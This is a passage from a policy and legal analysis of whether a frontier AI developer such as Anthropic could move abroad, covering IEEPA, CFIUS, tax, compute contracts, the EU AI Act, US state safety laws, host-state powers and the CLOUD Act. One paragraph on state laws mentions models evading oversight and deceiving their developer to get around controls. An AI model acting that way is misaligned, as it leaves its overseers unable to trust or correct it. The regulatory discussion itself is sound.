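A developer could move abroad without moving its data centres, because a company in Vienna can rent computers in Virginia. This would suit a developer that only wanted a different company law or different investors, but it would not free the developer from US government control. Anton Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, doubts that a European Anthropic could keep its American computing capacity if the administration objected, since the government could restrict both remote access and chip exports. BIS's authority over remote access under export law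 is uncertain, but the government could use IEEPA instead, because a cloud contract with an Austrian company is a transaction with a foreign national.

### Freezing transactions under IEEPA

To use IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States. He can then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

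Almost any real move by an American company would meet the foreign-interest condition, because a new Irish parent, an Irish bank or an Irish landlord would be a foreign national for this purpose.

The requirement of a foreign threat is harder to meet, because an American company's wish to leave is a domestic event. Redwood Research expects the government to argue that advanced AI would pass out of American control, and notes that the US has already used IEEPA to restrict American investment in chips abroad. That precedent concerned China, and a finding that a developer's move to Ireland created an extraordinary foreign threat would be new. Still, moving to a friendly country would not guarantee protection, since the US has used IEEPA against officials of the International Criminal Court, which sits in the Netherlands.

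Courts do sometimes limit IEEPA, and in 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that it does not authorise tariffs. Redwood Research distinguishes that case from a ban on leaving, because tariffs are taxes and a ban would be an outright restriction. The statute's wording supports this distinction, since it expressly allows the president to block and prohibit transactions.

The exemption for "information or informational materials" is a more serious obstacle. IEEPA does not let the president regulate their export "directly or indirectly", whatever their format. Model weights are files, so a developer could argue that the exemption covers them. In 2020 two federal courts relied on the exemption to stop restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. They found that measures against the app's business partners would indirectly restrict its users' videos and messages. The government revoked the underlying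 orders before an appeals court ruled on the question.

Model weights are a harder case than videos because they are mainly used to run a machine, not to tell or show people something. The Treasury's sanctions regulations commonly deny the exemption to transactions for exporting software subject to the EAR, and the statute itself excludes certain exports controlled for national security. A court could still read "informational materials" broadly enough to include weights, but this would protect only the part of the developer that is already easiest to move. Protecting its rent, salaries, bank accounts and chip orders would require a much broader reading.

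A freeze on those payments could be crippling. Redwood Research argues that any bank that wants to do business in the United States, as almost every major bank does, would have to avoid the company. The developer could sue, and the California judgment on the Pentagon dispute suggests that an order openly punishing a company for its opinions would be vulnerable to legal challenge. But the developer would need emergency relief in time to pay its staff, and the D.C. Circuit has shown that courts can defer heavily to the government when it cites national security.

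### When CFIUS could review the new parent

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews deals that could give a foreign person control of an American business. It has no general power to stop an American company from opening an office or renting a data centre abroad. Its power over a new parent company depends mainly on who would own and control that parent.

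Suppose Anthropic's shareholders exchanged their shares for shares in a new Irish company. Under the committee's regulations, a company formed abroad counts as a foreign entity if its principal place of business is outside the United States or its shares trade mainly on foreign exchanges. It is exempt if it can show that US nationals ultimately own most of its equity. An Irish parent with mostly American owners might therefore fall outside the committee's jurisdiction, although a company whose shares trade every day could struggle to prove who owns it.

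The committee would also look at control. According to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, the co-founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the directors. The nationality of the people who control that company and the trust could matter more than that of investors with small holdings.

If the move involved foreign investment, CFIUS would have a much clearer role. It could review a sale of the developer to an Austrian group or a merger that gave a European fund control. It could also review a minority investment if the developer worked with "critical technologies" and the investor gained a board seat or access to non-public technical information. The European "participation" that Pröll proposed could fall under this rule. Critical technologies include emerging technologies controlled under section 4817, which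 Lutnick cited in June 2026, so new export controls on model weights could also widen CFIUS's powers.

A full CFIUS review normally takes up to 90 days, after which the president has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. The statute bars courts from reviewing his decision, but they can review the procedure. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it.

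### Whether the government would use these powers

Redwood Research thinks the US government would block a developer from leaving, even for an allied country. It cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called AI dominance a "national security imperative", and the government's purchase of a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. It also notes that the US has threatened allies to make them enforce chip controls against China. It thinks the government could limit the diplomatic damage by targeting the developer narrowly, for example by prosecuting its leaders and denying it American cloud services.

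The administration's leniency towards chip sales to China suggests that it might also let a developer leave. Redwood Research answers that these sales bring money to American companies, and that the government can stop them later if chips become more important strategically. It would be much harder to bring back a developer that had left. The distinction is reasonable, and the June order supports the view that the administration can act quickly and severely.

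The order also showed that such action carries political risk, since customers, security experts and members of both parties soon objected. A ban on leaving would have to last for years, and it could hurt the many shareholders of a listed company. Sunnucks reports in *Data center diaspora* that the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Congress can vote to end an emergency under IEEPA, but the president can veto the resolution.

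Redwood Research is least convincing on gradual moves, which it expects would also bring substantial government backlash. Anthropic has been enlarging its foreign offices and has told investors it is expanding its data centres abroad, with no public sign that the administration has tried to stop either. The government might react differently if this expansion began to replace activity in the United States.

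### Computing power

Even with the government's consent, the developer would need somewhere to train its models. In early March 2026, just after the Pentagon dispute broke out, Leicht compared Anthropic's computing supply in the United States with Europe's. About a million of Amazon's Trainium2 AI chips were coming online for Anthropic at Rainier, Amazon's 2.2-gigawatt campus. That was more than 17 times the roughly 57,000 accelerators, or specialised AI chips, in all the public supercomputers of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme.

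The comparison is rough because the chips differ in performance and the European figure excludes private data centres, including those that American cloud companies run in Europe. Still, the European plans Leicht lists give little reason to think the gap has closed since. A proposed one-gigawatt supercomputer in France had reached only a memorandum of understanding, and the EU's planned AI gigafactories would not operate before 2028.

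Meanwhile, the leases Anthropic had signed but not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion in the first six months of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, and agreements after June added about $245 billion in minimum obligations. In one set of contracts, Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business over terms extending into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

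Estimates of Anthropic's total planned compute spending vary widely. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives one figure, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives roughly $800 billion. The estimates overlap and some include optional spending, so they can't be added together. A lower estimate is more useful for judging the cost of leaving. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a September Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. On those figures, a developer that moved all its computing abroad would still owe more than $400 billion for the capacity it left behind, unless it could resell or renegotiate it.

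Some contracts are also tied to a particular place for a long time. Certain power and data-centre arrangements run for 20 years, compared with five years for Anthropic's leases on chip equipment. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists a $50 billion partnership with Fluidstack for sites in Texas and New York, a $35 billion agreement with Lambda in Nueces County, Texas, and a $9.1 billion agreement with Riot Platforms in Rockdale, Texas.

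Anthropic said in its prospectus that most of its data centres are in the United States, which exposes it to new regulation, building moratoriums and power failures, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*, which draws on Dow Jones. Anthropic also warned that its other sites might not make up for the loss of a large one, as Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports. In November 2026 voters favoured restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and Sunnucks cites a Goldman Sachs analysis that moratoriums could delay up to 45% of planned American data centres.

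The prospectus also covers government action against the company. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the Pentagon dispute and the June export restrictions, and warned that similar measures could follow. Newsbeast adds selective enforcement and visa decisions affecting employees to the list. Companies include remote possibilities in such lists partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely these events are. Anthropic's proposed remedy for its dependence on American data centres is more informative. It intends to build more capacity abroad to "reduce concentration risks", a plan that one executive quoted by Sunnucks calls "diversification, not an exodus".

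### Capital

Leicht's other practical objection to a move was financial. Frontier developers need far more capital than European markets usually provide, and in March Anthropic was preparing to go public. He argued that the company would want to list before its main rivals, and that relocating would mean starting again with investors and perhaps accepting a weaker listing in London in late 2027.

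That part of his argument is now out of date, because Anthropic listed on Nasdaq ahead of OpenAI. The offer price of $83 a share valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Anthropic itself was due to receive about $79.4 billion of the proceeds, and that its market value reached around $2 trillion on the first day. At the end of June it already held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

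The two sums total about $211 billion, before subtracting any spending since June. That would pay for a large move, but it is only about half of the fixed payments in the $518 billion estimate. Anthropic would have to keep raising or earning money, and much of it would come from Americans either way.

A foreign parent would not automatically lose access to American investors. Arm, the British chip designer, is listed on Nasdaq, and an Irish Anthropic could apply to stay listed there. The danger to its funding would come from a freeze under IEEPA, or from investors' fear of one.

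### The tax bill

Section 7874 of the US tax code limits what a company can gain by putting a foreign parent above its American business. It generally applies when a foreign company acquires substantially all of an American company's property, either directly or by acquiring its shares. If the American company's shareholders receive at least 80% of the foreign company in exchange for their shares, the US generally treats the foreign parent as an American company for tax purposes.

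An exception applies to groups with substantial business in the new parent's country. To qualify under Treasury regulations, a group must have at least 25% of its employees, pay, tangible assets and income there, and the parent must be resident there for tax.

Anthropic would almost certainly fail this test today. Zvi gives its headcount as about 5,300, so it would need about 1,325 employees in the chosen country. The London office space would hold only 800, about 15% of its staff. Most of the company's data centres are in the United States, so it would probably fail the asset test as well.

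An Irish parent with the same shareholders would therefore be foreign under export law but American under tax law. The developer would avoid an immediate tax bill for moving because it would still be taxed as an American company.

The developer could try to get below 80% by merging with a large foreign company. The table shows how large that company would have to be, assuming the developer is worth $1.5 trillion, the merger uses only shares, and both companies are valued at their market value.

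| Old shareholders' stake in the new parent | Value of the foreign partner | Treatment of the parent under section 7874 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | Up to $375 billion | American for tax purposes |
| From 60% to just under 80% | Above $375 billion, up to $1 trillion | Foreign, but for ten years the American group has limits on using losses and credits to reduce certain taxes |
| Below 60% | Above $1 trillion | Foreign, and section 7874 does not apply |

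Few foreign companies are large enough to help. A European government or fund could not easily solve the problem with cash, because the calculation generally disregards shares issued for cash in such a deal. A successful merger could also leave American shareholders owing tax on their own gains. If it gave foreigners control, CFIUS could review it.

Selling the business to a foreign company would be a real exit for tax purposes, and a much more expensive one. The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes a cash sale in a single year with a taxable gain of $1.3 trillion:

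$1.3 trillion × 21% = $273 billion

The assumed gain is roughly the $1.5 trillion IPO valuation minus the $211 billion in cash, since a company makes no gain by transferring cash. The calculation assumes that everything else, such as the models, know-how and brand, has no remaining cost to deduct. It uses the 21% federal corporate rate and ignores state taxes, debts and any further tax shareholders would owe when they received the money.

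Past losses would not reduce the tax bill much. Zvi reports an accumulated deficit of $132.9 billion, but $113.2 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. If the remaining $20 billion or so were fully deductible, it would save about $4 billion. A tax bill of around $270 billion would exceed the cash Anthropic had after its offering, and the buyer would still need well over a trillion dollars. The developer would do better to let a foreign subsidiary fund and own new models from the start, although the subsidiary would have to pay for any existing technology it built on.

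### Who could leave more easily

A young company has much less to lose by moving. Suppose a start-up has 20 employees, is worth $50 million and rents all its computers. On the assumptions used above, an asset sale would cost it at most $10.5 million in federal tax. It might avoid the tax entirely, because moving five employees to Vienna would satisfy the headcount part of the 25% test. It would also have no 20-year power contracts and would attract little attention in Washington. But it would have to leave before it became successful, while it still needed to raise the money and find the chips to reach the frontier.

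A research team can leave more easily still. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could go abroad with their own money, but it doubts that their knowledge would be enough to compete with American companies. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 without taking a frontier model with them. It became one of Europe's best-known AI developers, but it has not displaced the American leaders. A team would leave behind its previous employer's weights and trade secrets, so it would first have to build a new model with much less computing power.

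An established developer can put new capacity abroad more easily than existing capacity, because it does not have to move chips out of an American data centre or break a lease. Alphabet announced a $15 billion data-centre project in Malaysia the day after the November elections. Stanislav Kazanov of the software company Innowise, whom Sunnucks quotes, expects training to move abroad more readily than the systems that answer American users, which need to be nearby to respond quickly.

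Most of Anthropic's computing would pass that test. According to Tom's Hardware, the company spent less than a third of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. Thomas Anglero, who runs a Norwegian AI firm, argued against moving abroad and told Sunnucks that frontier developers need their data centres in the United States. His technical reason is also the delay in answering users, which matters much less for training.

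New foreign sites would still need chips whose export the US government can control. Anthropic's strategy is to secure buildings early and commit to most of the chips later, so that it can choose the latest hardware when a site is ready. Abroad, this could commit the company to a building years before it knew whether the US government would allow the chips to be exported there.

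## Which obligations stay the same and which change with the address

A developer that left the United States with the government's consent would keep most of its duties under AI safety law. The main statutes cover models on sale or in use in a territory, so whether they apply depends mostly on where the customers are. Moving would have more effect on which authorities can give the company orders, which courts hear its disputes, and what rules apply to models it never sells.

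### AI laws that follow the customers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether the company is "established or located within the Union or in a third country" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). The Act calls such a company a provider. Under the definition in SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope*, a provider develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. White & Case's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) adds that the Act covers the provider of an AI system, such as a chatbot, if people use the system's output in the EU.

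Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Providers must test these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026.

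The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of $50 billion:

$50 billion × 3% = $1.5 billion

The maximum fine is the same for a provider in San Francisco, Dublin or Zurich, because the calculation uses worldwide turnover. The Commission can impose a smaller fine, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

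Three American states have passed very similar frontier safety laws. California's SB 53 came first, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces its text. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, which had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This includes affiliates' revenue, so a group can't get below the threshold by dividing itself between countries.

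A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of certain single incidents killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

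New York's RAISE Act copies most of this but shortens the ordinary reporting deadline to 72 hours and requires large developers to register with the state. Illinois's SB 315 has the same deadline and its own registration requirement, and from 2028 it requires a yearly audit by an independent firm. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither of the other states has an equivalent audit requirement. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

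The three laws differ in how they connect a developer to the state. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) takes this to cover developers that make their models available there, and notes that companies that only use or host another developer's model are exempt. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses similar words, but only in its section on registration. SB 53 has no clause on territory.

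Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that all three laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means practically every major developer in the world. This is clearly right for New York. It is probably right for sales in California too, but the California law doesn't mention accessibility, so the answer depends on interpretation. California courts presume that the state's statutes don't apply to conduct elsewhere unless the legislature shows that it meant them to. A developer in Dublin would find it hard to avoid publishing a report on a model it sells to Californians, but it would have a better argument against reporting on what its researchers do with another model in Dublin.

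| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds as California | Same thresholds as California |
| Connection to the territory | Model placed on the EU market | No clause on territory | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | For registration, model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state |
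| Ordinary deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

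The state penalties are small for a company of Anthropic's size, since it would take 500 violations at $3 million each to equal the $1.5 billion EU fine. New York and Illinois can each add $1,000 a day for failure to register. A developer would probably worry more about an attorney general publicly accusing it of breaking its own safety framework.

New York opened registration in November 2026, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Developers must give the address of their principal place of business and file again after any material change (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). A developer that moved its headquarters to Dublin would therefore have to file again in New York, but little else would change.

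A developer could escape the state laws more surely by giving up its customers in those states. Dougherty (2026) reports Illinois lawmakers' estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market. Lawmakers who want their bill to matter have a reason to prefer a high figure, but giving up even half that share would be expensive.

Congress could override the state laws, which would help a developer in San Francisco as much as one in Dublin. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirms that there was still no comprehensive federal AI statute in October. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes several bipartisan bills that would add audits, tests before release and powers to shut down dangerous systems, but none of the bills has become law. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports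 that a Democratic redraft of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so developers would still have to follow the stricter state rules.

### What a European address changes

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has the same powers over a provider wherever the provider has its seat. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. If it finds a problem, it can require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses access or ignores such an order risks the same 3% fine.

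The provider's location affects how the Commission collects a fine. Under the EU treaties, the Commission can use member states' courts to enforce a decision that requires a company to pay. American courts generally refuse to collect another government's fines, so against a Delaware company the Commission would have to rely on assets in Europe. A developer with billions of dollars in European sales would still have strong reasons to pay. A Dublin parent would bring more of the group's assets within the Commission's reach but would give the Commission no new powers over the model.

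A European parent company might not make it easier for the AI Office to get access to Anthropic's models. If the weights stayed on American servers and the US government issued another order like the one of June 2026, the Irish parent might need an American licence before it could let European officials test the models. Without one, the company could face an EU fine for refusing access or American penalties for granting it.

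Under the EU AI Act, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. The Act also applies to these representatives, according to the text of Article 2 published on Better Regulation. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Providers of certain open-source models don't have to appoint a representative unless the model has systemic risk.

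A developer that moved to Dublin would not need an EU representative, as long as the Irish company itself was the provider. If the old Delaware company kept marketing the models under its own name, it would remain a provider outside the EU and would still need one. Moving to London or Zurich would not remove the duty, because both are outside the EU. Appointing a representative costs a large developer little, since an existing subsidiary in Dublin can fill the role.

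### Models that stay inside the company

A move could matter more for models that a developer uses only internally, such as to write code or help with research. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act's introductory text also suggests that the rules don't cover purely internal use if it is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights.

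This exclusion has limits. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, so a provider that plans to market a model can have duties before releasing it. If the developer builds an internal model into a service it sells in the EU, it can no longer treat the model as purely internal.

American state law covers internal use much more extensively. In all three states, a large developer's framework must address the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company, and the periodic risk summaries are specifically about internal use. The definition of a critical safety incident also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no customer has ever used the model.

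Suppose a developer trains a new model in Dublin and lets only its researchers there use it for a year. New York's Act would cover the model only if someone developed or operated part of it in New York. A few engineers in a Manhattan office might be enough to meet that condition. California's duty to report on the model would be open to challenge, for the reasons given above. Illinois's law has no general clause on territory, so whether it applies would be similarly uncertain. The EU's AI Act would largely not apply until the developer prepared to sell the model.

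A developer could therefore have fewer reporting duties for an internal model in Dublin than in San Francisco, despite the EU's reputation for strict regulation. The same is true of London and Zurich, and a host state keen to attract developers could choose not to add more. But the developer would have to move the research itself, because a new parent company would not change its duties for a model that its staff still trained and used in California.

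### Courts, investors and employees

The law of the place of incorporation governs most disputes between directors and shareholders. A parent company that moved from Delaware to Ireland would lose Delaware's specialist business court and its rules on public benefit corporations, and would come under Irish company law. It could write its public purpose into a new constitution, but its lawyers would have to rebuild the public benefit arrangement under Irish law.

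American securities law would still apply if the shares stayed on Nasdaq. Foreign companies listed in the United States can often use lighter reporting rules, but not if Americans hold more than half of their voting shares and the business has a strong link to the country, such as having most of its assets there or being run principally from there. An Irish Anthropic with its present shareholders and data centres would probably have to report much as it does now.

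Employment law mostly depends on where people work, so redomiciliation would not change the employment rights of an engineer who stays in San Francisco. An engineer who moves to Dublin can generally claim unfair dismissal after a year, whereas most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason. But the engineer may find it harder to leave for a competitor, because California enforces almost no clauses that stop employees from working for a rival, while Irish, British and Swiss courts will enforce reasonable ones.

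Protection for whistleblowers would change too. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. This protection is part of California's labour code, so a researcher in Zurich could not count on it. Ireland and the United Kingdom have general whistleblower statutes that cover private companies. Switzerland has none, because its parliament rejected a proposal in 2020, and employees there rely on ordinary employment law and the courts. This is a drawback of Zurich for a developer that presents its move as a way to become more trustworthy.

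### The host state's own powers

Moving to another country also gives that country's government more power over the developer. The United Kingdom, Ireland (as an example of an EU member state), Switzerland and Singapore all have laws that could give them such power, though few of these laws were written with AI in mind.

#### Access to data and emergency orders

The British government has unusually strong powers under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. It can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires the operator to maintain the ability to carry out surveillance warrants. The operator must normally keep the notice secret. The Act defines telecommunications operators so broadly that an online AI service might well count as one.

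These notices can go to companies abroad that serve British users. In 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest optional cloud encryption in Britain after reports that it had received one, so an American address offers limited protection. A national security notice, which can require an operator to take steps that the government considers necessary for national security, can go only to an operator in the United Kingdom. A developer that moved its business to London would therefore become easier to reach with such a notice. A senior judge acting as an independent commissioner must approve both kinds of notice.

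The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, allows a judicial authority in one member state to order a service provider in another to hand over electronic data for a criminal case, wherever the data is stored. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The rules cover foreign companies that offer relevant services in the EU, so many American developers would already have to comply. Member states also keep their own national security powers. In 2025, the Netherlands used a 1952 law to intervene in the management of the chipmaker Nexperia.

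Swiss surveillance law places duties on communications companies, and a plan to extend those duties led the encrypted-email company Proton to begin moving infrastructure abroad. It is unclear how far the law would cover an AI chatbot. The Swiss constitution also lets the federal government issue urgent orders to protect the country's security without waiting for parliament. The government used emergency powers in 2023 to push through the takeover of Credit Suisse, but that bank was far more important to Switzerland than a newly arrived AI company would be.

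Singapore's police can demand access to computers and assistance with decryption during criminal investigations. Under the Cybersecurity Act, a minister can also direct any organisation to take measures against a serious and imminent cyber threat to national security or essential services. The government could plausibly try to use that power against a developer if it believed the developer's model was capable of major cyberattacks.

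American law allows secret orders other than "is informed" letters. The FBI can use national security letters to demand certain customer records from communications providers, and can usually forbid them to disclose the request. A developer that kept an American subsidiary would remain exposed to these orders while becoming more exposed to the host state's. It could substantially reduce its American exposure only by moving its people, systems and business out of the United States.

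#### Screening of takeovers

After a move, the host state may treat American investors as foreign. If Anthropic became an Irish company, for example, Ireland might be able to stop Amazon from buying control of it. Irish law requires investors from outside the EU to notify the government of many larger acquisitions in sensitive fields, including AI, and a minister can block the deals or attach conditions.

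Under the United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act, a buyer of more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors must get government approval first, even if the buyer is British. One of the sectors is AI, including AI for cybersecurity, so a frontier developer would very likely be covered. A purchase made without this approval has no legal effect. The government can also review other acquisitions that might threaten national security.

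Singapore's Significant Investments Review Act applies mainly to companies the government designates. Investors need approval to pass certain ownership thresholds in a designated company, and the company needs approval to appoint its chief executive and directors. The government could therefore gain a say in who runs a developer by designating it. Switzerland has long had no general screening of foreign takeovers. Its parliament adopted a screening law in December 2025, but the law is aimed at buyers that foreign states control, so it would not cover an ordinary purchase by Amazon. The government did not expect the law to take effect before 2027.

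These laws could help a developer that fears a hostile takeover, but they could also stop it from raising money from its preferred investor. They would apply in addition to any CFIUS review.

#### Rules on AI itself

Of the four, only the EU member state has binding rules specifically for general-purpose models. The Commission enforces these rules under the AI Act, so the Irish government would have little influence over how they applied to a developer in Dublin.

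The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers. Switzerland decided in 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and adapt its own laws, but it has no general AI act. Singapore relies mainly on voluntary frameworks, testing tools and agreements such as its memorandum with Anthropic. Data protection, consumer and criminal law apply to AI companies in all three countries.

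A developer that sold only in its host country would have fewer local AI duties in London, Zurich or Singapore than in Dublin. A company that sells worldwide loses this advantage because the AI Act applies to its EU sales.

### Why data in Europe can remain within American reach

A data centre in Dublin does not reliably protect European customers' data from the American authorities, though customers sometimes assume it does. In 2016, Microsoft persuaded an appeals court that a US warrant could not apply to emails it kept in Ireland. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, before the Supreme Court had decided the case, and changed the law so that such warrants could cover data stored abroad.

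The Act applies to companies that provide electronic communication services or remote storage and processing to the public. A provider under the jurisdiction of an American court must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. A service that stores users' conversations with a chatbot would probably count as a provider, though courts have had little occasion to decide this.

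If an American company's Irish subsidiary stores conversations in Dublin, the parent company can usually instruct the subsidiary to hand them over. An American court is therefore likely to find that the parent controls the data, even though the servers are in Ireland.

If the parent is instead in Dublin and the subsidiary in San Francisco, the subsidiary cannot give orders to its parent, but its engineers may have access to European conversations because they maintain the service. The subsidiary may have to produce those conversations if it has a legal right to them or, in some courts, the practical ability to obtain them. The Irish parent could also receive a demand directly if its own business in the United States were enough to give an American court jurisdiction.

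The group could reduce this exposure by keeping European data in a separate system that American staff cannot access. But if it rents the servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the American authorities could seek the data from the cloud company instead. Encryption helps only if the cloud company cannot obtain the keys, and even then the model has to process readable text to answer a question.

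Under the Act, American officials need a suitable legal order to obtain data from European servers. For the contents of stored communications, this generally means a warrant based on probable cause. The Act was not designed for obtaining model weights, which are the developer's own property and not a customer's communications, so the authorities would use other powers to get them.

A move could also subject a developer to conflicting laws. EU data protection law restricts transfers of personal data ordered by a foreign court unless an international agreement or another legal ground supports them. Swiss criminal law can make it an offence to collect evidence in Switzerland for a foreign authority without permission. An American court may consider these laws but can still order disclosure.

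A CLOUD Act agreement between the United Kingdom and the United States, in force since 2022, lets each country's authorities send certain requests directly to providers in the other. It also gives providers a specific procedure for asking an American court to cancel or change an order that conflicts with British law, if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States. Neither the EU nor Switzerland has such an agreement in force. London therefore offers more legal certainty about these conflicts than Dublin or Zurich, although the agreement also makes access to data easier for investigators in both countries.

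### Before and after moving the parent

The table assumes that an American developer sets up a new parent company in one of three cities and keeps the same shareholders and customers. The American subsidiary, staff, weights and data centres stay where they are. The Dublin column also assumes that the Irish company becomes the provider of the group's models in the EU.

| | Before, with an American parent | Parent in Dublin | Parent in London | Parent in Zurich |
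|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act duties and maximum fine | Apply to models on the EU market | No change | No change | No change |
| EU authorised representative | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| California, New York and Illinois safety laws | Apply as each takes effect | No change except updated registration | No change except updated registration | No change except updated registration |
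| Models used only inside the company in the US | State reporting duties | No change | No change | No change |
| US export law | Applies | Still applies, and the parent becomes a foreign person | Same as Dublin | Same as Dublin |
| US corporate tax | American company | Probably still treated as American | Same as Dublin | Same as Dublin |
| Data stored in Europe | Within reach of the CLOUD Act | Often still within reach, with a possible conflict with EU law | Often still within reach, with an agreement to handle conflicts | Often still within reach, with a possible conflict with Swiss criminal law |
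| Disputes between directors and shareholders | Delaware law | Irish law | UK law | Swiss law |
| Employment law for existing staff | Depends on place of work | No change | No change | No change |
| Review of a later takeover | CFIUS, if the buyer is foreign | CFIUS where it has jurisdiction, plus Irish screening of non-EU buyers | CFIUS where it has jurisdiction, plus UK screening of all buyers | CFIUS where it has jurisdiction, plus Swiss screening of some state-controlled buyers once the law is in force |
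| Secret and emergency orders | American orders, and some foreign ones through sales abroad | The same, with more exposure to Irish orders | The same, with more exposure to British orders | The same, with more exposure to Swiss orders |

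## Technology companies that moved or split across borders

Five technology companies show how governments have responded to cross-border moves. None is a frontier AI developer that left the United States, but each had people, code, owners or suppliers in several countries when it came under government pressure.

Manus, which makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore, and its case shows the limits a home state can put on a company's departure. Kaspersky tried to convince the United States that Russia could not use it against Americans, and TikTok tried to do the same about China. The cases of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, and Proton, a Swiss email company, show how much a host state interferes with companies based there.

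### Manus and its home state

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, is usually called Manus too. The company does not train its own large models. Its software runs on Western ones, as Crellin (2026) notes in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. This made the company much easier to move than a frontier developer.

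#### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

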